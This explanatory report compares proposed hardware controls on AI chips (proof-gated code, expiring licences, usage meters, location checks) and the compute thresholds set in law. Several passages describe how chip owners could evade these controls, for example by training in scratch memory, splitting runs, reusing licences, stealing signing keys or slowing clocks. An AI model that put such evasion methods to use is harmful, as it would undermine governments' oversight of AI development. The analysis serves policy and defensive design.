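# Proof-gated workloads compared with licences, usage meters and location checks on AI chips

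## Four ways to decide whether an AI chip may run

An AI chip, or accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor designed for the large matrix calculations used in artificial intelligence. It normally runs any program its owner loads. Researchers have proposed chips that would run only if a certain condition is met. The condition may depend on the program itself, an authority's permission, how much computing the chip has already done, or where the chip is.

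These controls differ in how much someone must know about the program. A location check requires no such knowledge, while checking that a program has some safety property requires a lot. That knowledge is hard to get and awkward to share, so it matters which policy goals require it.

### Chips, workloads and FLOP

A workload is the program and data that a chip, or a group of chips, is running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes every workload as a chip taking in data, processing it and putting out different data. In training, the inputs are a dataset and a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The weights start random, and the chip adjusts them repeatedly until the model does better at some task. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the chip combines them with a user's input to produce an answer.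 A physics simulation takes a starting state and computes the next one. The chip's circuits do all three by multiplying and adding, and nothing at that level distinguishes training from a physics simulation.

The usual measure of a workload's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. An H100's peak speed is roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month, while one would need almost 8,000 years. A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a speed in FLOP per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an otherwise careful comparison of AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the legal thresholds as operations "per second", but the thresholds apply to the total over all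 of training.

Regulators are interested in chips because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are hard to control. Anyone can copy them and send them abroad in seconds, whereas a chip is a physical object that an inspector can count, and few companies make it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that design is concentrated in Nvidia and fabrication in TSMC, while ASML and a few others supply the manufacturing equipment. The paper cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them could leave almost all other electronics alone. The computing used in the largest training runs had also grown more than fourfold a year over a decade, and GPT-4 took about a million times as much as the first GPT model, from 2018.

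Controlling chips is still an imperfect way to govern AI. O'Gara and colleagues warn that developers may eventually be able to train dangerous models on cheaper, more widely available hardware. Manufacturers are also still making chips without any of these controls, and each month of delay adds to the stock that regulators would find hard to govern.

### The four questions

A proof-gated workload may run only if it comes with a valid formal proof about the program. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of a property that the program must have, and supplies a proof that the program has it. A checker in the hardware goes through the proof step by step and blocks the program from starting if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the program or whether they are trustworthy. Formal methods also have a more modest role in chip security. O'Gara and colleagues recommend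 them for the small components that would do the guarding, but doubt that anyone could verify every component exhaustively. Proof-gating is one kind of content-level check, a category that covers any check of what a workload does, including checks that use signed records or re-compute samples of the work.

Under offline licensing, a chip runs at full speed only while it has an unexpired licence, a signed digital permit that the chip itself checks. Each licence unlocks a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or slows until the owner obtains another. Expiry gives the authority control over the chip. Petrie and colleagues observe that an owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop, whereas blocking a renewal only hurts the owner.

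A usage meter allows a chip to run until it has used up its allowance. The meter is a protected counter of the chip's activity, such as clock cycles or FLOP. AI chips already have performance counters for debugging, but users can reset them, so a meter for regulators would need stronger protection. Meters and licences are usually combined, because a licence for a set amount of work can't be enforced unless something measures the work. A meter can also enforce a fixed cap without a licence.

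A location check tests whether a chip is where it should be, usually by timing the chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known place. Petrie and colleagues expect this typically to identify the country and little more, although a server close to the chip could locate it much more precisely.

### Reporting and stopping

Any of these controls can report to others or stop the chip, and often the same component could do both. A meter might send a regulator a signed total each month, or it might halt the chip when the total reaches a fixed limit. Petrie and colleagues call reporting "verification": a prover, normally the chip's user, makes a claim that a verifier can check. Verification can't prevent a breach by itself, because someone has to notice the breach and punish it. Punishment is little help against a terrorist group that does not fear it or a state powerful enough to resist it.

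Enforcement blocks the breach directly. It is technically harder, and it gives whoever sets the rules a strong, easy-to-use power over everyone's machines. A binding commitment falls between the two. The owner commits a set of chips to a rule for a fixed period and cannot undo it, and others can confirm that the commitment is in place.

Owners may want verification for their own reasons. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, compares the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers suspected the worst because sellers could not show how far a car had travelled. A developer who can show which tests a model passed, without handing over the model, is like a seller with an odometer.

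Enforcement methods also differ in how much discretion they give an authority. A general rule, such as a ceiling on the FLOP in any training run, treats every owner alike, while a discretionary control lets an authority decide case by case whether a particular owner's chip may run. Licences are inherently discretionary because the issuer can decline to renew them. Petrie and colleagues also classify location limits as discretionary, because whoever runs the reference servers decides which areas are allowed and could shut down a chip by refusing to answer it. A proof gate, at least in principle, lets through anyone with a valid proof, so the power lies with whoever writes the specification.

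### When the owner is the attacker

All four controls have to work on a machine kept on the premises of the person they restrain. Chip security has mostly protected users' secrets from outsiders, but here, as O'Gara and colleagues stress, the users themselves may be the attackers, and they have physical access to the chip.

The basic tool is the digital signature, which depends on a pair of keys. The chip signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a message came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. A chip that stores an authority's public key can likewise check whether a licence is genuine. In secure boot, the processor checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level software that operates it, and does not start if the signature is wrong.

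Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, state or software that others can verify remotely. These statements often come from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading or altering the work inside it. O'Gara and colleagues caution that existing versions have known weaknesses, and that their designers did not plan for an untrusted operator with physical access and no inspector nearby.

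Tamper protection guards against physical attack. Tamper-evident measures, such as special seals, make tampering leave traces that an inspector can spot quickly. Tamper-respondent measures act on their own, for instance by deleting the chip's keys when someone opens the casing. The protection needed depends on the opponent. A seal may deter an owner who fears discovery, even one with a large budget, but if the owner does not care about being discovered, the chip has to disable itself.

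One proposed platform could support all four controls. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, joins the AI chip to a second, auditable processor, the guarantee processor, inside a secure enclosure that wipes secret keys if anyone interferes with it. The guarantee processor monitors the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip, and can report on them or block them. Authorised parties, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states, can update its rules. In a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and colleagues list location limits, compute caps and licences among its uses. A general-purpose guarantee processor could in principle check formal proofs as well, though the content-level checks they describe rely on signed records. They are confident that some variant is feasible, but for early versions they set aside co-author David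 Dalrymple's founding vision of a chip that would enforce agreed rules entirely by itself and never have to send information to an authority.

### Two meanings of "proof"

Policy writing often uses "proof" both for a logical guarantee about a program and for a signed record of something that happened. IFP, for example, wants hardware that can "prove" how much computing went into a model or that the model passed a safety test, and it proposes to do this through attestation, which produces a signed record. That usage is reasonable, but it blurs a difference that affects what each control can achieve.

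A formal proof is a chain of logical steps showing that a program meets a specification, such as never writing outside the memory allotted to it. If the proof is valid, the program meets the specification on every run and for every input the specification covers, and a checker can confirm this before the program runs. The guarantee covers only what the specification states, and it assumes that the chip faithfully runs the same program that the checker examined.

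Signed records, which Petrie and colleagues call receipts, provide evidence about a run. Each guarantee processor would sign a statement of what data its chip processed and how, and pass it along with the result. If three devices contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a model, their receipts could be combined into one that gives the total, and then converted into one that shows only that the total was below some limit. This lets the developer keep the details private. Receipts can also provide facts that can't be determined from the program's text, such as which dataset a developer fed in.

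The weakness of a signed record is that it depends on the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues note that a secure module can process its input correctly and still produce an untrustworthy output if someone corrupted the input first. Anyone who extracts the private key can also sign anything. A formal proof has no key to steal, but the hardware that enforces it still needs protection, and a harmful program can pass with a valid proof if the specification is badly chosen.

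Zero-knowledge proofs let one party convince another cryptographically that a computation came out as claimed, without revealing the data behind it. They do not fit neatly on either side, because they concern a particular run, as a receipt does, but need no trusted chip. IFP describes such methods as "egregiously expensive" for AI.

### What the controls are for

Six policy goals recur in this literature, and they make very different demands on a chip.

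- Keeping chips from barred parties. The United States restricts exports of high-performance AI chips, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion to the countries it means to exclude.
- Capping the size of training runs. Total training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and it is much easier to state as a number than "dangerous capability" is.
- Being able to halt development. Petrie and colleagues imagine states that come to fear losing control of AI and want to assure one another that nobody is training anything more capable than what already exists.
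- Showing that safety steps were taken. A developer might need to demonstrate that a particular test was run on a particular model, and that nobody changed the model afterwards.
- Preventing misuse. Here the chip's view is limited. A model that searches software for security holes may do the same computation whether its user means to repair them or exploit them, as Petrie and colleagues concede.
- Keeping model weights where they belong. Weights are files, and a thief who copies them has the model. One remedy is to encrypt them so that only approved chips can use them, with the developer's safeguards still in place.

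Lawmakers are more interested in some of these goals than others. Nearly all the frameworks that CSIS compares include protection of model weights. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required the ability to shut a model down fully, but the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York omit this duty.

### The thresholds in law

Lawmakers have already set compute thresholds for training runs. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's frontier AI act uses the same figure. According to the consultancy KPMG, the act has been in effect since 1 January 2026.

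New York's RAISE Act also uses it, and separately defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*). Governor Hochul signed an amended version, close to California's law, on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

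The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, still contains that figure and lets the Commission amend it or designate models below it. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

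The laws also differ in what they count. The EU text refers to floating-point operations, while New York's threshold, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, covers "integer or floating-point operations". Chips can also do matrix arithmetic on integers, so a meter that counted only floating-point operations could miss part of what New York regulates. The problem is hypothetical for now, because these laws leave the counting to developers and don't require a meter on the chip.

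## What logic allows each control to establish

Each of these controls works as a function that takes the hardware's observations and returns one of two decisions, run or stop. Let o(W) be everything the hardware observes about a workload W, and let c be the control. If o(A) = o(B), then c(o(A)) = c(o(B)), so two workloads that produce the same observations either both run or both stop. Randomising the decision would not help distinguish them, because both would have the same probability of running.

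The point is almost trivial, but it limits every control, however well engineers build it.

### Two jobs in one data centre

The following example is a reconstruction with invented numbers, not a case from the literature. A company runs 10,000 H100s in a licensed data centre. At 40% of peak speed, they perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month. The law allows the company to serve its existing models to customers but forbids it to use that much computing to train a new one. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token (a word or piece of a word) when serving, and about three times as many in training. The company could therefore use the month's computing to process about 50 trillion tokens for its customers, or to train a forbidden model on about 17 trillion.

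Suppose the same chips could be running either forbidden training or a lawful service, and the meter shows 10^25 for both. A location check times replies from the same building in either case, and the licence is the same file with the same expiry date. Combining the three readings doesn't help, because each is identical for both jobs. The controls will either let the forbidden training through or shut down the lawful service.

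If training and serving produce the same usage reading, a meter that also recorded network traffic might tell them apart, because training usually moves data between chips in patterns that serving does not. This could fail if the company disguised one job as the other. Such a meter would also already be checking what the workload does.

Licences can also bring in information from outside the chip. If an inspector discovers the training run, the authority can refuse the next licence, and the observations differ from then on. In that case the inspector has told the two jobs apart, and the licence only passes the result to the chip.

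Many policies don't need to distinguish between two workloads. A rule that nobody in a building may use more than 10^25 FLOP a month, for any purpose, treats both alike, and so does a rule that keeps chips out of a certain country. A crude control is inadequate only when a policy must treat two workloads differently but the control's observations are the same for both.

### Proof-carrying code

A proof gate adds the program itself to what the hardware observes. The idea comes from work on operating systems. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted to let users install their own code in the kernel, the core of an operating system, where one bad memory access can damage the whole machine. Existing systems interpreted such code slowly or inserted extra checks into it. With proof-carrying code, the host does its checking once, before the program starts:

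1. The host publishes a safety policy. This includes a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, the safety predicate. If the formula is true, the program can't break the policy. The policy also lists the rules of inference that proofs may use and a precondition, which is what the host promises about the state of the machine when the program starts.
2. The program's author works out the safety predicate, proves it, and sends the proof along with the machine code.
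3. The host computes the predicate again from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes exactly that formula.
4. If the proof is valid, the host runs the code at full speed with no further checks.

One of Necula and Lee's examples is a kernel table in which each entry has a tag and, 8 bytes further on, a data word. A user's program receives the address r of its own entry. It may read both words, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. Writing mem[r] for the contents of memory at address r, the main part of the precondition is:

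readable(r) and readable(r + 8) and (if mem[r] ≠ 0, then writable(r + 8))

The program adds one to the data word if the tag permits it. It has seven instructions, and it reaches the tag in a roundabout way, by computing r + 8 and then subtracting 8 again. Its safety predicate is that, for every r and every state of memory, the precondition implies:

readable(r + 8) and readable(r + 8 − 8) and (if mem[r + 8 − 8] ≠ 0, then writable(r + 8))

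Almost all that remains is to prove that r + 8 − 8 = r. Because a 64-bit register wraps round to zero after its largest value, this equation holds only if r is a valid register value, which the precondition also guarantees. The host checked the finished proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

Finding proofs is much harder than checking them. Necula and Lee also wrote four packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. Their theorem prover, which they describe as a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds per proof when it succeeded unaided, and sometimes a programmer had to supply a missing arithmetic fact. Checking took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. The filters ran about ten times as fast as interpreted ones. One filter saved enough time to make up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets, little more than a second of traffic on their network.

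The core of the proof checker took only about five pages of C code, and it uses no signatures or keys. Altering a program almost always changes its safety predicate, so the old proof no longer fits. If the altered program does pass the check, it still obeys the host's safety policy.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could keep a list of approved programs, signing popular models and common simulations as safe so that chips would always run them. The list can include programs about which nobody can prove anything significant, but it depends entirely on the signer's judgement. Petrie and colleagues warn that a model's potential for misuse may become clear only long after its release.

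A proof gate could separate training from serving in the data centre. Only training changes a model's weights, so the specification might make the memory that holds them read-only. A developer can prove that a serving program complies, but not that an ordinary training program does, because training writes to that memory.

### Chips that run only proven code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed extending this method from software to machines. Its central idea is the provable contract, in which secure hardware checks that an action meets a formal specification before the action takes place. This generalises the smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out a transaction when certain conditions hold. The paper calls hardware under a provable contract provably compliant. A provably compliant graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual type of AI chip, should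 run only proof-carrying code that meets its specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro would let a provable contract check signatures or zero-knowledge proofs, with or without formal proofs about the workload, so an offline licence could be one of its conditions. "Meta-contracts" would govern changes to the contracts, for example by requiring a vote.

In a scenario from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a terrorist group uses AI to design and release a virus. The gate on the AI chip is one of several points where provable contracts could block the group. Data-centre GPUs would not run uncertified AI programs, chip factories would sell only GPUs with the checks built in, and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.

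In the proposal, people write the specification, with AI helping them to make it complete. AI finds the algorithms and writes the code and the proof, but must never write the checker. This would let people use programs from an AI they don't trust, just as Necula and Lee's host could use code from strangers. *Provably safe systems* gives the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics whose proof checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

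Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of these proven programs to be ordinary software rather than neural networks, because the inner workings of a language model look too messy to verify. An AI would write the software, or researchers would extract what a trained network had learned and turn it into readable code. A chip that required proofs about a model's behaviour would therefore have to block nearly every AI model now in use. Requirements on the surrounding program, such as which memory it may write to, are far easier to meet, since that program handles the weights only as a long list of numbers.

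The paper's subtitle calls this approach "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level abilities in all areas). Its argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which establishes that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since even the largest computers have finitely many states, the argument goes, a safety property without a proof must have some violation, and a capable AI might find it. This is correct in principle for a finite machine, because every state could be checked. But the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to write down, so a system may still be safe even if nobody has managed to prove it. The theorem therefore supports the word "only" much less than the paper suggests.

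### Rice's theorem

A common objection is that computers cannot verify software in general. The precise version is Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The proof shows that such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes, which no algorithm can answer in all cases. Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program squares its input. To find out whether some program P finishes, we could write a new program that first runs P and then squares its input. The new program squares its input exactly when P finishes, so the algorithm's answer would also reveal whether P finishes. The same method works for other properties.

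This does not refute proof-gating, because a proof gate only has to check whether a particular string of symbols is a valid proof of a particular formula, which is easy. It does not have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

However, the gate also refuses safe programs that come without a proof. For some properties, such as never writing to forbidden memory, some safe programs must have no proof in the checker's logic. If every safe program had one, an algorithm could decide the property by searching through all possible proofs while also running the program on every input to look for a violation. One of the two searches would eventually succeed, but Rice's theorem rules out such an algorithm. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and on a real chip the difficulty is how long the search would take.

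Programmers can often avoid refusal by writing programs that are easy to prove safe. Necula and Lee point out that they can add a run-time check wherever a proof is hard to find. For example, testing each address before writing to it may slow a program down, but it makes the program's safety easy to prove.

### What the specification leaves out

A rule that only forbids writing to the protected memory holding the weights is a badly chosen specification, because it lets harmful programs through. The company could copy the weights into the memory for temporary results and train them there. Its program would never write to the protected memory, so its proof would be valid and the chips would train the forbidden model. A stricter limit on temporary memory would also hamper the serving program, which needs a lot of it. The company could also spread training across many runs by loading slightly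 different sets of weights as fixed models and keeping whichever scored best. Each run would be genuine serving, though this would be an extremely inefficient way to train a large model.

Some properties are much easier to specify than others. Tegmark and Omohundro note that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but they put off the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, find even narrower ideas of AI safety too vague to enforce automatically for now. As a stopgap, they suggest requiring developers to devote a certain amount of computing to supervising each model they deploy, using whatever method the developers choose. A chip might be able to measure that amount, but the supervision could still be useless.

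In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to an AI system's answers instead of its program. The system supplies a machine-checkable proof that its answer follows from signed inputs under published rules. They built working versions for computing taxes, checking that autonomous vehicles comply with rules, and making recommendations transparent. They exclude free-form prose and treat the correctness of the specification and the authenticity of the inputs as separate problems. A proof-gated chip has the same problem with inputs, because a program can behave exactly as proved while processing a mislabelled dataset.

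A proof about one program also doesn't establish the total compute used by several. Suppose the limit on a training run is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer divides the work among ten programs, each with a proof that it uses at most 2 × 10^24 FLOP. All ten proofs can be correct while the total reaches twice the limit. Detecting this requires a record that follows the work from chip to chip, which the receipts in the flexHEG design are meant to provide.

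Even receipts are less reliable when the parts of a system barely communicate. Petrie and colleagues discuss mixtures of experts, in which several networks each handle some of the inputs. If a developer trains the networks separately, a chip cannot easily detect that its network is part of a larger system. The researchers still expect limits to be useful, because smaller experts make the system weaker and regulators can lower the limits to compensate.

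### Intent and later use

Observing more of the workload helped in the data-centre example, but for some policies even observing all of it would not be enough. The search for software flaws, discussed earlier, can serve repair or attack. If a bank's security team and a gang of thieves each ask the same model to search the same banking software, the programs, weights, inputs and outputs can be identical bit for bit, so o(A) = o(B) even if the hardware records everything.

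Aarne and Petrie argue from the same example that maliciousness "is not an intrinsic property of the computation itself" and usually depends on what someone does with the result. Petrie and colleagues add that a chip cannot establish who really benefits from a workload. Better engineering would not change either fact. A content-level check can distinguish training from serving better than a meter can, but it is no better at distinguishing repair from attack.

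A trusted third party could provide the missing context, for instance by vouching for the bank. But Aarne and Petrie observe that this party would then have considerable power over who may use the chips, which amounts to a discretionary control. They also list indirect remedies. Location checks and licences could disable chips that fall into the wrong hands. A chip could run only certain models with safeguards in place, or screen for particularly risky types of biological data. Each of these might keep some malicious users from doing harm, although none detects a bad purpose.

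Tegmark and Omohundro claim that proven AI on compliant hardware can "eliminate misuse", since no user can make a system do what it provably cannot do. This is true of acts the specification forbids to everyone. But a specification that forbade searching for software flaws would stop a bank's security team as well as thieves.

### Criticism of formal verification for AI safety

Critics have mostly attacked the step from mathematical proof to the physical world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay from August 2024, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. By the essay's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for around a fifth of the risk, so even perfect verification of the software would leave about four-fifths of it.

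The essay is most persuasive about biology. It argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require a detailed simulation of the human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes of a single minimal cell's life. One commenter objected that the original proposals were often narrower, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, or AI hardware that provably can't work outside a given area. This reply seems right for chips, since a specification about memory or operation counts needs no model of biology.

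The essay's point about identity is harder to answer. Even a flawless proof about a machine doesn't show that a particular machine is the one the proof describes. A hidden circuit or a manufacturing defect could make the proof irrelevant, and checking for either requires close physical inspection. Necula and Lee deliberately left the cache, timing and interrupts out of their processor model because a complete model would have been extremely complex and hard to trust.

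Steve Omohundro has described an attack that exploits this sort of gap. In many memory chips, certain patterns of access flip bits in neighbouring rows, so a program could change memory that, according to its proof, it never writes to. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro proposes extending the proof to show that the program also never accesses memory in a dangerous pattern. This works for attacks that someone has already discovered and described. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Omohundro accepts that any formal claim of security is relative to a specified class of attackers.

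The same discussion produced a bet on whether such proofs are feasible for physical objects. The test case was a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked, one of the projects Goldhaber and Omohundro recommend. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who favours formal verification as one safety method among several, bet $10,000 against another participant's $1,000 that nobody would have a verified design and three working copies by the end of 2026. The other participant later put the chance of meeting that deadline below 10%, having seen no relevant project start. Omohundro declined to bet and said only that such projects should happen. A lock is much simpler than the secure enclosure that a proof gate would need, so the slow start is discouraging.

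Other objections concern neural networks. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing library, argues that even a network with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. Treating the chip's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would make the task easier but the conclusions irrelevant. Omohundro replied to similar doubts that a proof needs only bounds on the results and can use a range for each number instead of an exact value. Simple versions of this method give ranges too wide to be useful. In Omohundro's own example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the simplest rules for ranges put x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Such errors accumulate across the billions of operations in a large network. Omohundro expects more sophisticated provers to find the true bounds, but concedes that bounding the behaviour of complex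 networks may not be fruitful.

Omohundro prefers an alternative in which the AI produces a simpler program or control policy for the task, together with a proof that it is safe, so nobody has to verify the network. If the AI can't do this, it "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another commenter thought this rule would almost certainly make such systems "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it covered every potentially dangerous use. The rule looks practical for an industrial controller, where a short program may be good enough. It is much less plausible for tasks like open-ended conversation, which nobody has programmed well by hand.

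In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro also recommends software "harnesses" that check each action a model proposes against formal rules before carrying it out. The network can then run without a proof, which avoids the objection about its size. But a harness would not stop the forbidden training run, because the run only produces a file of weights and takes no outside action for a harness to check.

### What a proof omits about the chip

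A proof gate can't detect some things that the cruder controls detect well. A program and its proof are files, so copies of them are just as valid on smuggled chips in a barred country as in a licensed data centre. Necula and Lee's host could accept code from strangers because the check doesn't depend on who supplied it. For the same reason, the check can't show who owns the chip.

A proof could be added to a location check. The specification would require the program to get a fresh signed reply from a reference server before it starts work. The proof would establish that the program sends the request and obeys the reply, but the evidence of location would still come from timing the reply.

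A proof that a program meets a specification does not expire. If governments agreed to halt AI development, existing proofs would still be valid, and chips would still accept the programs. To stop those programs, the authorities would have to replace the specification on every chip or make the chips depend on something that expires, such as a licence.

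## Engineering designs for expiring licences and usage counters

Following a 2024 working paper by Gabriel Kulp and others at the research institute RAND, O'Gara and colleagues divide offline licensing into three parts: the licence, a meter that counts the chip's work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the count reaches the licensed amount. Researchers have described all three in some detail but published few tests, so most of what follows rests on their calculations and estimates.

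### One licence from issue to expiry

The simplest detailed design comes from James Petrie, lead author of the flexHEG study. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposed adding licences to existing AI chips through a firmware update. A licence would go through these steps:

1. The owner reads the device number of each chip and sends it to the authority. For chips with no internet connection, an email from another computer would do.
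2. The authority writes a small file containing the device number, a licence number and an allowance, such as 10^15 clock cycles. It signs the file with its private key.
3. The chip finishes secure boot and looks for a licence in its permanent memory. It checks that the signature is genuine, that the device number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance makes sense (a negative one would not).
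4. The chip records the licence number as used. It then adds the allowance to its meter and starts work.
5. Every clock cycle reduces the allowance by one. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and if it has none, it refuses to compute until one arrives.

The signature stops owners from writing their own licences. The device number stops them from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the rising licence number stops them from reloading an old licence. In step 4, the chip records the licence number before adding the allowance because otherwise an owner could cut the power between the two actions and reuse the licence.

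At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an AI chip, the example licence would last about a week.

The chip has to store the last licence number when it has no power, in memory that the owner can't rewrite. Ordinary flash memory is easy to rewrite, and signing the record doesn't help because the owner could put back an earlier record with a valid signature. Petrie suggests using electronic fuses, which a chip can burn but never restore. The H100 appears to have suitable memory, since Nvidia's documentation describes protection against loading old firmware, which requires such memory. However, a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare. If each licence burns one of 100 bits, a chip that runs continuously for five years needs licences lasting about 18 days each, and longer licences make it slower to switch the chip off.

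Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. This would probably be less work than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, because the firmware would not have to distinguish between types of workload. The main weakness is that everything depends on the firmware. If the manufacturer signs one flawed release, users can exploit the flaw indefinitely on any chip that has not moved to a later version. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) rates the firmware version as easy to introduce but low in resistance to tampering.

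### Stopping a chip by withholding renewal

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a deadman's switch, which halts the chip unless it keeps receiving permission. An owner could block an order to stop, but withholding permission works even if the chip is in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. A lawful owner can still run an isolated data centre by bringing licences in on a storage device.

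The flexHEG design applies the same principle to rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip if it goes more than about three months without a firmware update. An owner who disliked a new rule could then delay it but not avoid it.

The drawback of this approach is that the authority can't stop anything immediately. The chip keeps running until it has used its current allowance, and its owner may have saved up more licences for this situation. The authority could refuse new licences until the chip attests that it has used the old ones. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest adding a real-time clock, so that a licence could expire on a fixed date even if unused. Attackers would then target the clock, since slowing it down would extend every licence.

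In the firmware design, an unplugged chip loses the rest of its current allowance but keeps unused licences in its memory, so a smuggler could unplug a chip, move it and start it again. The later, embedded design avoids this because the chip must ask for fresh permission each time it starts.

Expiry also makes lawful users depend on the authority's security. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, all the chips would stop for good once their allowances ran out. If the attacker stole the key, they could issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and signatures that need several parties to cooperate. Licences should also last for days at a time, so that a network failure doesn't shut down a data centre.

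### Thousands of small off-switches

An attacker who defeats the firmware can use the whole chip. The embedded design spreads the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs. For example, a block might route data left if an address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. If the block has no allowance, the data doesn't get through and the chip's results are useless. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

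Each block starts with an allowance of zero and produces a random 128-bit number. The owner sends this number to the authority, which returns it signed as a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, adds to its allowance, and reduces the allowance by one for each operation it permits. An old licence cannot be reused because the next request contains a different number. Even if 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips had received two licences a day for five years, the chance that a new number matched an old one would be only about 10^-25.

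The embedded design therefore needs no permanent record of past licences, whereas the firmware design needs no random numbers and lets the authority issue licences in advance. Petrie would include some blocks that work differently, in case one method fails. One variant burns a fuse bit per licence, and 2,000 bits would cover five years of daily licences. Others use different cryptography, because a quantum computer might break the usual signatures.

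The blocks would take up little room. The signature check needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. They would take up 0.5% of the chip's area only if designers could pack them as densely as the rest of the chip. Petrie acknowledges that placing thousands of blocks could complicate the physical layout, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate work.

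Communication is a smaller burden. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, but 10,000 blocks producing 16 bytes each would need 160 kilobytes, so the estimate fits a chip with several hundred blocks. Either amount is easy to transmit, but the operator of an isolated data centre may object to any new route for data to leave.

The embedded design is meant to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. A more ambitious goal is to stop a hostile state. The blocks can't be added to a finished chip, so the design would protect only future hardware.

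### What happens when the allowance runs out

A throttled chip could stay on, with either one function slowed, such as moving data to and from memory, or everything slowed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in RAND's scheme an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its performance. A single chip at that speed would be almost useless for AI. But 100,000 of them can do as much arithmetic as 1,000 at full speed, so a very large owner would still have substantial computing power.

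Petrie and colleagues propose a different fallback, a baseline ruleset that always permits certain safe or small-scale uses. This would limit the harm an authority could do by refusing a licence. But an authority could not reliably force owners to update the baseline, so any loophole in it might last as long as the chips.

O'Gara and colleagues and several other researchers cite Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent. Intel offered it on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors, and customers could either buy a one-time licence to activate a built-in feature or pay for metered use. The product showed that a manufacturer can sell a chip with some functions locked and unlock them later.

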